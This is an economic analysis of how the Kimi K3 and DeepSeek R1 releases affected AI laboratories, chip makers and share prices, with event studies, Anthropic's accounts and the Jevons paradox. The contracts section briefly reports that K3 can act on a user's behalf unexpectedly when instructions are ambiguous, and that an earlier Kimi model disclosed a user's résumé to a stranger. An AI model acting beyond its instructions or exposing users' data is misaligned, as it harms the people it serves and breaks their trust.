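Within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on Sunday 19 July 2026 because demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limit of what it could serve. It promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added computers, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). The pause applied to new consumer subscriptions, and existing subscribers kept their access, according to Liu and Zhang's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

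For those few days, incumbents could not lose chat customers to Moonshot, however good or cheap K3 was. American export controls keep the most advanced chips out of China, and *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) presented the pause as a sign of the resulting shortage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed that Moonshot lacked the chips to meet the surge, but told the Associated Press that the main reason was probably that Moonshot had underestimated K3's popularity. A company can correct a bad forecast much faster than it can overcome a national chip shortage.

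The pause is also weaker evidence about open-weight models than about Moonshot, because it came before K3's weights were public. Once a model's weights are public, other hosts can serve the customers the developer turns away, so the developer's chip shortage no longer limits how many customers can use the model.

Better Chinese chips would erode this protection over time. Taboga expects more competition in serving models if Chinese chipmakers can produce good processors in large numbers. The incumbents also have to keep securing computing capacity, which is one reason Anthropic has committed to buying so much of it.

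### Contracts and legal liability

Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies often can't use a model without a suitable contract. They need to know where their data will be stored and who can read it, and they want records that an auditor can check. Many also want indemnification, a promise by the supplier to cover certain legal losses. Model weights downloaded from the internet come with none of these, and the customer has nobody to sue if the model causes harm.

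Customers who buy directly from a Chinese developer also have to consider Chinese laws that, according to Taboga, require companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are. They can avoid sending data to such a company by using an American host, as Lindy does. According to Nagle and Yue, some businesses wrongly believe that a Chinese model exposes their data even when it runs on local machines. As customers learn more, incumbents could lose the protection this belief gives them.

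There are early signs that regulated industries, where one would expect the most resistance, are adopting Chinese models. LaunchLemonade, which provides AI agents to these industries, told CNBC that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had become one of its five most used (Quartz, 2026). If established hosts offer the same guarantees as OpenAI or Anthropic, the incumbents would lose most of their contractual advantage.

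Companies that host a model can guarantee how they handle data more easily than how the model behaves. Moonshot has warned that its K3 model can make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. An earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. A cautious legal department could reasonably reject a model over either problem, wherever it runs.

American suppliers have disappointed customers too. In the summer of 2026, a dispute with the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The outage gave businesses that depended on those models a good reason to arrange a second supplier. Customers also seem reluctant to sign the long contracts that would protect suppliers' revenue. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the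 digital-asset company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

### Usage data and the dispute over copying

When a programmer corrects or discards a model's work, the company running the model learns something about what a good answer looks like. It can use this to train the next version, which may attract more users and produce more corrections. Anthropic has a great deal of this data from businesses, and OpenAI has it from the largest base of paying consumers. Rivals can't buy this data, and releasing open weights doesn't automatically give it to them, because a customer who runs K3 on an American host sends no corrections to Moonshot.

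A rival may be able to get some of the benefit by distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges, using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said these focused on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which are also K3's strengths. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied training K3 on such data. Critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic is badly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

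An incumbent's profits depend heavily on how much of its lead a rival can copy and how quickly. Taboga gives two reasons to think that copying has limits. First, a model that only imitates another learns what to do in the situations the original gets into. Once it makes a mistake the original would not have made, it faces a situation its training didn't cover. This risk builds up over a long job. If the model has an independent 0.5% chance of making such a mistake at each step, it has about a 10% chance of making at least one in 20 steps and a 63% chance in 200. Incumbents train their models by reinforcement learning on the situations the models actually reach, so these models get practice in recovering from their own errors. Second, incumbents hide or summarise their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material for a copier.

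These arguments apply best to a laboratory that only copies. A rival can start from copied answers and then use reinforcement learning to teach its model to recover from mistakes. DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning for R1, so Chinese laboratories know how to do this. Distillation could then save a rival months of work, even if it never produced a finished product by itself. Taboga considers the question open, and outsiders probably can't settle it without knowing what went into the models.

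### A steady lead in quality

Nagle and Yue found that open models were taking less time to match the best closed model's score on the GPQA test. The average fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. They attribute the recent speed mainly to greater investment by Chinese laboratories, so the speed is not proof of copying. The gap is probably wider in practical work than on tests. Experts told Michigan Public in July 2026 that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind.

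An incumbent can stay ahead only by replacing its best model before rivals match it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3, and it took first place on the index where K3 had come third. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. Anthropic also needed a lower price. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described it as part of an effort to keep customers who were moving to cheaper Chinese models.

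A developer can also lead in things other than power. Some customers want speed, others need a model that handles speech or video, and a writer may prefer one model's style. The incumbents sell families of models at different speeds and prices, so a rival could match their most powerful model without matching the rest of the range.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when K3 came out, was $16.8 billion. This was 45% more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz considers it a marked slowdown by Anthropic's standards. He attributes much of the slowdown to a decline in the practical quality of Anthropic's models relative to their competitors. Users disliked several versions of Opus, including Opus 5, even though it topped the index. He names one competitor, OpenAI, whose new Astra model impressed people that quarter.

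## How lower expected profits become lower share prices

One slow quarter, such as Anthropic's in the summer of 2026, costs shareholders little. The share price depends much more on what investors conclude about the years that follow. A share is a claim on whatever a company can eventually pay out, so in theory the company is worth the sum of its expected future profits, each discounted for the wait and the risk:

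value = profit in year 1 / (1 + r) + profit in year 2 / (1 + r)² + profit in year 3 / (1 + r)³ + …

Profit here means the cash left for shareholders after the company has paid for its investments. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors demand for holding shares this risky. At a rate of 10%, $110 expected in a year is worth $100 today, and $110 expected in ten years is worth $42. A rival's cheap model can shrink the yearly profits or end them sooner. It can also make them look less certain, which raises r.

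### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year in rent, the profit above what it needs to stay in business, and investors expect this to continue for 20 years. At a 10% discount rate, the rent is worth $8.5 billion today. If a rival's release leads investors to expect only 10 years of rent, the value falls by 28%, to $6.1 billion. It falls by less than half because investors had already discounted the later years heavily.

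The loss is much larger if investors had expected the rent to grow. In the last column of the table, the rent starts at the same $1 billion but grows 20% a year.

| Years the advantage lasts | Value of level rent | Value of rent growing 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $8.5 billion | $47.0 billion |
| 10 | $6.1 billion (28% less) | $13.9 billion (70% less) |
| 5 | $3.8 billion (55% less) | $5.5 billion (88% less) |

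When profits grow faster than the discount rate, each later year adds more to today's value than the one before. Most of a fast-growing company's value therefore comes from later years, which gives a rival plenty of time to reduce those profits. The company's value also falls more when higher risk raises the discount rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 12% cuts the value of 20 years of constant profits by 12% and the value of 20 years of growing profits by 21%.

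These percentages apply only to the rent. A company that also has cash or a business the rival doesn't threaten loses a smaller share of its total value.

### What a one-day fall measures

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 because investors' beliefs about its future profits changed, long before R1 could have had much effect on its sales. If investors had valued a company at 100 and now see a one-in-three chance that it is worth only 50, the new price is two thirds of 100 plus one third of 50, or about 83.

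Other beliefs could explain the same fall equally well. Investors might be certain of a 17% loss, or see a 17% chance of losing everything. They might also have given the halving a one-in-five chance before the news, in which case a 17% fall means they now put the chance at about one in two.

A quick recovery doesn't prove that the original fall was a mistake, because a one-in-three risk usually doesn't come true. A small fall doesn't prove that a release is harmless either, because investors may have expected the release. When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known, the company's value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz says this was because traders already knew its models had gone through a difficult period.

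Prices also move for reasons that have little to do with profits. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened the next day at $111.50, briefly making the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97.17, 13% below the opening price. Investors' expectations for its profits over the next 20 years probably didn't change that much in an afternoon.

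### Commitments and debt

Fixed bills make shareholders' losses larger in percentage terms. Suppose a company's future sales, minus the costs that vary with use, are worth 300 in today's money. It has promised to buy computing worth 180 and owes lenders 20, which leaves 100 for shareholders. If a rival cuts the 300 by 10%, to 270, the company still owes 200, so the shareholders' part falls by 30%, from 100 to 70. If the 300 fell by a third, the shares would be worth nothing, and lenders and suppliers would bear any further loss.

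Unlike a debt payment, a promised purchase of computing gives the company something it can use or resell. A company that lost customers could cover the bill for computing it no longer needed if it could resell that computing at the price it had agreed to pay. Whether it can depends on why the rival is cheap. If the rival has a new method that needs far fewer chips, spare computing might lose value just when the company wants to sell it. A rival that is simply another good supplier would not have that effect, and the rival's customers might even want to rent the spare computing.

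### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026 gave outsiders their first detailed view of how exposed a frontier laboratory is. Its figures ran only to the end of June and did not include a total for the company's commitments. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures and the total (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*; Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

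| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin of 15% of revenue, about $2.5 billion for the quarter, leaves out pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. It is the better guide to the underlying business. (Mowshowitz, writing before the amendment, had only a press figure of 11%.) The $23.3 billion net loss is mostly an accounting charge from a rise in the value of Anthropic's convertible notes, so it is of very little use for judging the business.

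Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on the donation charge and on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. It also estimated that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is only 3–4% of revenue but nearly a quarter of the adjusted operating profit. A further 10% price cut, with no change in use, would have removed about two thirds of that profit.

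Chinese laboratories were probably not the main cause of that $600 million. 陈 (2026), in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事*, a Tencent News feature, reports that the price businesses actually paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68, and attributes most of the drop to OpenAI's new models. In the week of 7 September, developers on OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. Some of the price cuts may also have cost Anthropic little, if the new versions were cheaper to run.

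Anthropic could cut prices a long way before it lost money on each answer. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion in revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. High prices pay for that research, so a price war would threaten the development of Anthropic's next model well before the current one became unprofitable to run.

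Investors are paying for profits that Anthropic doesn't yet earn. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 150 times its annualised third-quarter adjusted operating profit. At a 10% discount rate, a company with constant profits would need to earn $150 billion a year for ever to be worth that much. Anthropic therefore resembles the case in the right-hand column of the first table, and a modest change in how long investors expect its lead to last could remove a large part of its value.

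#### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, according to the amendment, and almost all of that is for computing and infrastructure. Earlier counts were lower because they were based on the October version, where readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven deals, 70% of it non-cancellable.

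About $213.8 billion of the new $895.4 billion total covers deals that Anthropic can still end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. The remaining $680 billion or so is much harder to get out of. Anthropic expects nearly half of the total to come due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter ran at $68 billion a year, so sales have to grow by about half to cover the average computing bill, before paying any staff.

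Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending. Kahn found that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it took in over the next three months.

None of this makes Anthropic likely to run out of money soon. At the end of September, before it sold its shares, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. Its debt is only $6.2 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The long contracts were an advantage in autumn 2026, when computing was scarce and cost more on short contracts. They would become a burden if computing got cheap or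 Anthropic's sales stopped growing.

#### What Anthropic told investors about rivals

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. It also said it might have to reduce token prices, which Kahn treats as the main threat to its margin over computing costs.

In its prospectus, Anthropic stressed regulation more than price when discussing foreign competition. It warned that strict rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and expand faster, according to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*. Mowshowitz points to another claim in the prospectus, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to speed up its own research. This defence would rely on staying ahead of cheap models rather than matching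 their prices.

American companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk is weak evidence that managers expect it to happen. The accounts are better evidence, and they show that price cuts had already affected revenue in the quarter of K3's release.

### Chip designers and the Jevons paradox

Lower token prices hurt a chip designer only if people buy less computing in total. That total is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing each task needs. R1 alarmed chip shareholders because it seemed to show that each task needed far less computing.

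The usual reply is that cheaper AI will increase the total use of computing. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheap steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Whether it holds for AI depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the price of a task falls in line with the computing it needs, total computing rises when elasticity is above one and falls when it is below one.

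| Elasticity | Total computing if each task needs half as much | If each task needs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19% less | 50% less |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.1 | 7% more | 26% more |
| 1.5 | 41% more | About three times as much |

Elasticity has to be higher still if the price of a task falls by a smaller percentage than the computing it needs. Suppose computing makes up half the price, and the rest covers staff, software and profit. Halving the computing per task lowers the price by only a quarter. For total computing to stay the same, that 25% price cut would have to double the number of tasks, which takes an elasticity of about 2.4.

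Researchers have measured elasticities between 0.7 and 1.1 on OpenRouter. These are too low to make chip designers safe, especially since much of the upper figure reflects customers switching hosts. An insurer with 10,000 claims to check each month won't have more claims because checking got cheaper. The case for the paradox therefore depends on new uses that take a year or two to develop, such as agents that work for hours on jobs nobody would have given to a model at the old price.

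Cheaper models can also shift demand away from one chip designer even if total computing grows. Someone who can run a good small model on a laptop doesn't need Nvidia's chips in a data centre, and Amazon and Google design chips of their own.

The condition is much easier to meet when a rival keeps its price low by accepting a thin margin. Each task then needs as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises demand for computing. K3 is closer to this case than R1 is, since Moonshot did not claim a breakthrough in efficiency. Not all of the extra demand would reach Nvidia, though. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's latest sales forecast assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, so the company would gain mainly from hosts outside China that run Chinese models.

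Nvidia has acted as if free models are good for its business. In August 2026 it gave away Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, argued that free AI increases demand for chips, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). In November it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. Huang had an obvious interest in making this argument, but Nvidia would be unlikely to spend money spreading free models if it expected them to shrink its market.

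### Nvidia's sales after R1

Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025, its first full quarter after R1's release. It rose to about $82 billion a year later, $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), and $115.8 billion in the latest quarter, which ended on 25 October. Quarterly sales are now more than two and a half times their level just after R1. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected chip sales to shrink were wrong, at least over this period.

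R1 did not necessarily cause the growth, or even contribute to it, and nobody can observe what Nvidia would have sold without R1. Nvidia's sales were already rising quickly before R1 came out. Afterwards, models improved enormously, which gave people reasons to use them regardless of price, and laboratories raised huge sums to train new ones.

R1's methods could have held Nvidia's sales back even though those sales rose. Suppose the methods had cut the computing needed per task by 90% everywhere, and that elasticity was 0.7. By the table above, demand for computing would have halved. Other causes would then have had to raise it nearly fourfold for Nvidia's sales to grow as they did in the following year. This assumption is extreme, because the methods did not spread everywhere at once.

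Some of the demand also depended on Nvidia's own support. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar said Nvidia was in effect backstopping huge debts for OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips in return. Such sales are a poor test of what customers want at a given price.

Taboga concludes more cautiously that use of both open and closed models grew over the same period and that demand for AI chips did not decline. This fits the Jevons account better than it fits the fear that drove the sell-off, but it doesn't show whether low prices or better models created the new uses.

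Nvidia has become more exposed to a fall in demand. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it would have to pay for many components even if customers stopped ordering. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so they can fall even when current profits are rising. Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after it announced its record October quarter, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), a news digest. Nvidia's profits had doubled in a year, but it had also forecast a gross margin of 71–72% instead of 75%, and investors had an accounting investigation and a change of chief executive to worry about.

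### Data-centre owners and companies that buy AI

Companies that rent out computing can earn money whichever AI model their customers use. Amazon's cloud service began to offer K3 alongside Claude on 18 September 2026, according to 陈. When a customer switches between them, Amazon may still collect a fee. But Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, and it booked a $53 billion gain on that stake in the second quarter. A fall in Anthropic's value would reverse some of that gain.

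Cloud companies also count on Anthropic as a customer. It has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google would need other customers for that capacity, and users of cheap models might not fill it.

Companies that only buy AI should gain. Suppose a software company has sales of 100, an AI bill of 10 and a profit of 20. If a cheap model halves the bill, profit rises to 25. The shares could then rise by up to a quarter if investors expect the saving to last. The savings could be large for simple work. ChinaTechNews reported that about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Some bills are large too. An AI consultant told Axios that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

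A company that switches to a cheaper AI model keeps the full saving only if its competitors can't switch too. Usually they can, because anyone may use the same model, and companies then compete by cutting prices, which passes much of the saving on to customers. A software company may even lose value if cheap AI lets newcomers copy its product.

Investors will find these gains much harder to see than the losses. If AI companies lose $20 billion a year in profit and 2,000 other companies share that amount equally, each of the 2,000 gains $10 million. That would barely move a large bank's share price, while the $20 billion loss would fall on a handful of AI laboratories and make front-page news.

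## What share prices did in January 2025 and July 2026

Share prices move every day, so a fall after a rival's release may be mostly due to other causes. Economists try to isolate the effect of the release with an event study, which estimates how much a share price moved beyond what would have been expected without it.

### How an event study works

The researcher first picks an event window, the few days in which investors probably learned the news. The next step is to estimate what the share would have done without the news, usually by fitting a line through several months of earlier daily returns:

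expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how far the share usually moves when the whole market moves by 1%, and α is its average return on days when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns over the window and check whether the total is larger than the share's usual unexplained movements. They also search the news for anything else that could have moved the price.

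Suppose Nvidia's shares usually move by 2% when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moves by 1%, and that their unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2.5%. Both numbers are invented but realistic for Nvidia. On 27 January 2025 the index fell 1.5%, which would normally take Nvidia down by 3%. Nvidia fell 17%, so its abnormal return was −14%, more than five standard deviations and too large to plausibly be chance. Over the two trading days around K3's launch the index also fell 1.5%, but Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Its abnormal return was −1.6%, less than half the two-day standard deviation of about 3.5%, so the fall was within Nvidia's normal range.

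Subtracting the market's return from a stock's return works badly when the news itself moves the market. In January 2025 the S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia's loss of $589 billion alone took more than a percentage point off the index. Subtracting the index's fall therefore removes part of R1's own effect. Nvidia's abnormal return was probably closer to −17% than to −14%.

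The choice of window can also decide the result. Prices fell a week after R1's release, so a researcher who had chosen in advance to study only the first three trading days would have missed the fall. Choosing the window after seeing when prices fell avoids this problem, but it guarantees that the researcher will find a fall.

Taboga gives the most complete set of returns for both episodes. These are plain price changes from the close on the first day of each window to the close on the last, with no expected return subtracted, so his work isn't a full event study. The R1 window runs from Friday 24 to Monday 27 January 2025, covering one trading day, and the K3 window runs from 15 to 17 July 2026, covering two. He chose the windows by following market commentary, calls their boundaries somewhat arbitrary, and doesn't claim that either release caused the price changes. He also doesn't treat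 the falls as an upper limit on a release's effect, because good news on the same days may have offset part of it.

### DeepSeek R1

Specialists noticed DeepSeek's R1 model as soon as it was released on 20 January 2025, and the general public noticed a week later. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store, as *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports.

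That day Nvidia lost over $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The loss was a record partly because Nvidia was so large. It was worth about $3.5 trillion before its shares fell 17%. Nvidia had added nearly $3 trillion in value over the previous three years, according to Nusca (2025) in *Fortune*, so it lost about a fifth of that gain. Arm and Broadcom, which design chips, and Oracle, which rents out computing, each fell by more than 10%.

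Investors worried about demand for chips. DeepSeek said it had trained its base model in about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta had used about 30.8 million for Llama 3. DeepSeek had also used a weaker chip that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that R1 could mean less need for chips, power stations and large data centres. Nvidia praised R1 but said that answering users' questions still takes large numbers of its processors.

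Much of this information had been public for a month before the crash. DeepSeek published its training cost on 27 December 2024, in its report on the base model. If investors had read that report and believed it, they should have sold chip shares over the new year. Perhaps most of them hadn't heard of it, or perhaps they took the figure seriously only after DeepSeek had built a strong reasoning model, R1, on the cheap base and outside analysts had tried it.

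The losses were limited to part of the market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, rose 289 points, or about 0.7%, on the day of the crash, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market*. Meta's shares rose 1.9% and Amazon's were almost unchanged. General bad news, such as worry about the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision two days later, would have hurt the Dow too. The only other news Taboga lists for this window is companies' earnings reports. So even without a formal adjustment, there is a strong case that R1 caused most of the fall in chip shares.

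By the next afternoon, Wall Street analysts were calling the reaction overdone (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). Nvidia's shares recovered most of their loss in February, fell again in the April tariff sell-off, and first closed above their old price in June 2025, more than four months after the crash. The wider market had lost about $1 trillion. It recovered all of that within a year and then rose further, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak*. There was far too much other news in those four months for share prices to show whether or when investors changed their minds about R1.

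### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, and this time prices moved at once, perhaps partly because investors had learned from R1 to watch for Chinese releases. K3 also surprised many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who, according to Gordon, had not expected a Chinese model this close to the American frontier for another six months.

The table gives Taboga's returns for both windows. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025.

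| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
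| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but K3 may not have been the only cause of the July 2026 fall. Companies were again reporting earnings, investors were already marking down chip shares, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

Each of these could explain much of the fall. World shares fell nearly twice as much as in the R1 window, although chip shares fell less. More of the losses were therefore outside the chip industry, as one would expect from a war that threatened oil supplies. The chip manufacturer TSMC fell 7% on the Friday, but it had just reported a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and shareholders sometimes sell after good results if they had hoped for better ones. SoftBank, the usual stand-in for OpenAI, fell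 9%.

Press reports at the time tended to blame K3 for the whole loss. Taboga cites a headline from the website TechTimes that attributed a $3.3 trillion loss in chip stocks to K3. Chip stocks worldwide fell 6.7% in Taboga's two-day window, so a loss that large over those two days would require them to have been worth about $49 trillion. Nvidia, the largest of them, was worth less than $6 trillion even at its peak that October. The $3.3 trillion figure probably covers the whole chip sell-off, including the part that came before K3.

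### What the different losers suggest

A war or a change in interest rates affects many companies at once, so it can't easily explain why one Chinese AI company lost a third of its value in two days while another gained 4%. Differences between companies over the same period are therefore better evidence of the two releases' effects than the fall in any index.

For the American companies, a crude way to remove general news is to subtract the return on the Nasdaq 100 from each company's own.

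| | R1, relative to Nasdaq 100 | K3, relative to Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −14.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Alphabet | −1.2 points | −3.4 points |
| Meta | +4.9 points | −2.1 points |
| Amazon | +3.2 points | +0.1 points |
| Microsoft | +0.9 points | +2.6 points |

After R1, Nvidia did far worse than other technology companies, and Meta, one of the biggest buyers of AI chips, did far better. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need less computing, which would hurt companies that sell computing and help those that buy it. After K3, Nvidia did only slightly worse than the index. Alphabet and Meta, which train their own frontier models, lagged most. Microsoft, which earns much of its AI income from renting out computing, did best.

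The Chinese returns fit the same explanation. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model, about five points behind the best closed model on the main capability index. K3 took first place among open models, and Zhipu had little else to sell. MiniMax's M3 had been the only open model that could take in images and video directly. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi have other large businesses, and their shares fell only slightly or rose. These returns are the main evidence for Taboga's view that K3 is one more good supplier.

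The main problem with this is that investors could not sell shares in a specialised AI laboratory in January 2025, because none of those in the table was listed. If Zhipu had been, it might have fallen by a third then too, and the two episodes would look more alike. Shares in young companies with one product also tend to be volatile, so part of the 35% fall may be an exaggerated response to a bad week for AI shares in general. The American differences, of two or three points over two days, are well within the ordinary movement of a single share, so the figures for Alphabet and Meta would mean little on their own.

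Still, the shift from chip companies to companies that make models appears in most of the shares that traded on both occasions. It also counts against Gordon's report that investors took K3 as a sign that heavy spending on computing no longer protects American companies. If investors had believed this, they would have expected the spending to stop, and chip shares should have fallen much further than the rest of the technology sector. The semiconductor index fell 2.7 points more than the Nasdaq 100, but chip shares had been doing badly before K3 came out.

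K3's effect on the value of American laboratories is especially hard to estimate. Futures contracts tied to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8%, but these contracts are thinly traded and Taboga regards them as a weak guide. Both falls were much smaller than those at Zhipu and MiniMax, as one would expect if Claude Code, ChatGPT's subscribers and contracts with large companies protect the American laboratories as well as their investors hope.

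### Other event studies of R1

Researchers have looked for companies that gained from R1's release as well as those that lost. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, sorted American companies by their exposure to generative AI before the release and compared the abnormal returns of the most and least exposed. The most exposed companies earned 1.2% more over the event window. Comparing the two groups over the same days removes the effect of news that affected both equally, which makes this design considerably stronger than a list of price changes.

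The gain was larger for companies that had trouble raising money and for those with business secrets to protect. Both results make sense if investors expected these companies to use R1 or a similar model. A company short of cash benefits most from a free model, and one with secrets can run the model on its own machines without sharing its data. Zhao interprets the gains as the value of cheaper AI adoption.

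The relative gain of 1.2% was small next to Nvidia's 17% loss that week, but it applied to many more companies. If the exposed companies had been worth a hypothetical $10 trillion together, 1.2% would have been $120 billion, or about a fifth of Nvidia's loss. The 1.2% is a difference between two groups, so the exposed companies may not have risen at all. Some of the difference could have come from investors who sold chip shares and had to put their money elsewhere in the technology sector.

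*Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant negative reaction in American semiconductor shares. The effect was stronger for specialised AI service companies than for the larger companies at the core of the industry. Taboga found the same pattern in July 2026, when specialised laboratories fell much more than conglomerates. Companies with a single AI product may lose the most value after any cheap release, whichever part of the industry the news is mainly about.

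### Later Chinese releases

A low price alone does not seem to be enough for a new AI model to make share prices crash. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with performance near the frontier, and the small version cost a tiny fraction of what K3 would cost three months later. But Gordon reports that V4 shocked the markets less than its predecessor had. By then investors had known for over a year that DeepSeek made good, cheap models, so Nvidia's share price probably already allowed for another one.

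Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5%, nearly twice as much as in the DeepSeek shocks of January 2025 and July 2026. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the fall to the American midterm elections and doesn't mention K3.1 Pro, though the dates alone could suggest a third DeepSeek shock. AI shares had been sliding since early October, so any separate effect of the new model would be very hard to detect.

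### The falls of November 2026

The Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships in the midterms. Investors feared that the new governors would pause data centre construction, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 could be at risk. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or $2.5 trillion. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 12%, Nvidia 9% and its competitor AMD 17%. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*), about three times its fall in either the R1 or the K3 window.

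The day before, the market as a whole had its best rally after a midterm election in 44 years, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). AI shares were already falling during the rally. An event study of the election with a one-day window would have found that the result was good for American shares, but would probably have found the opposite with a two-day window. Delayed reactions like the one to R1 are evidently not unusual, even when the news is widely reported.

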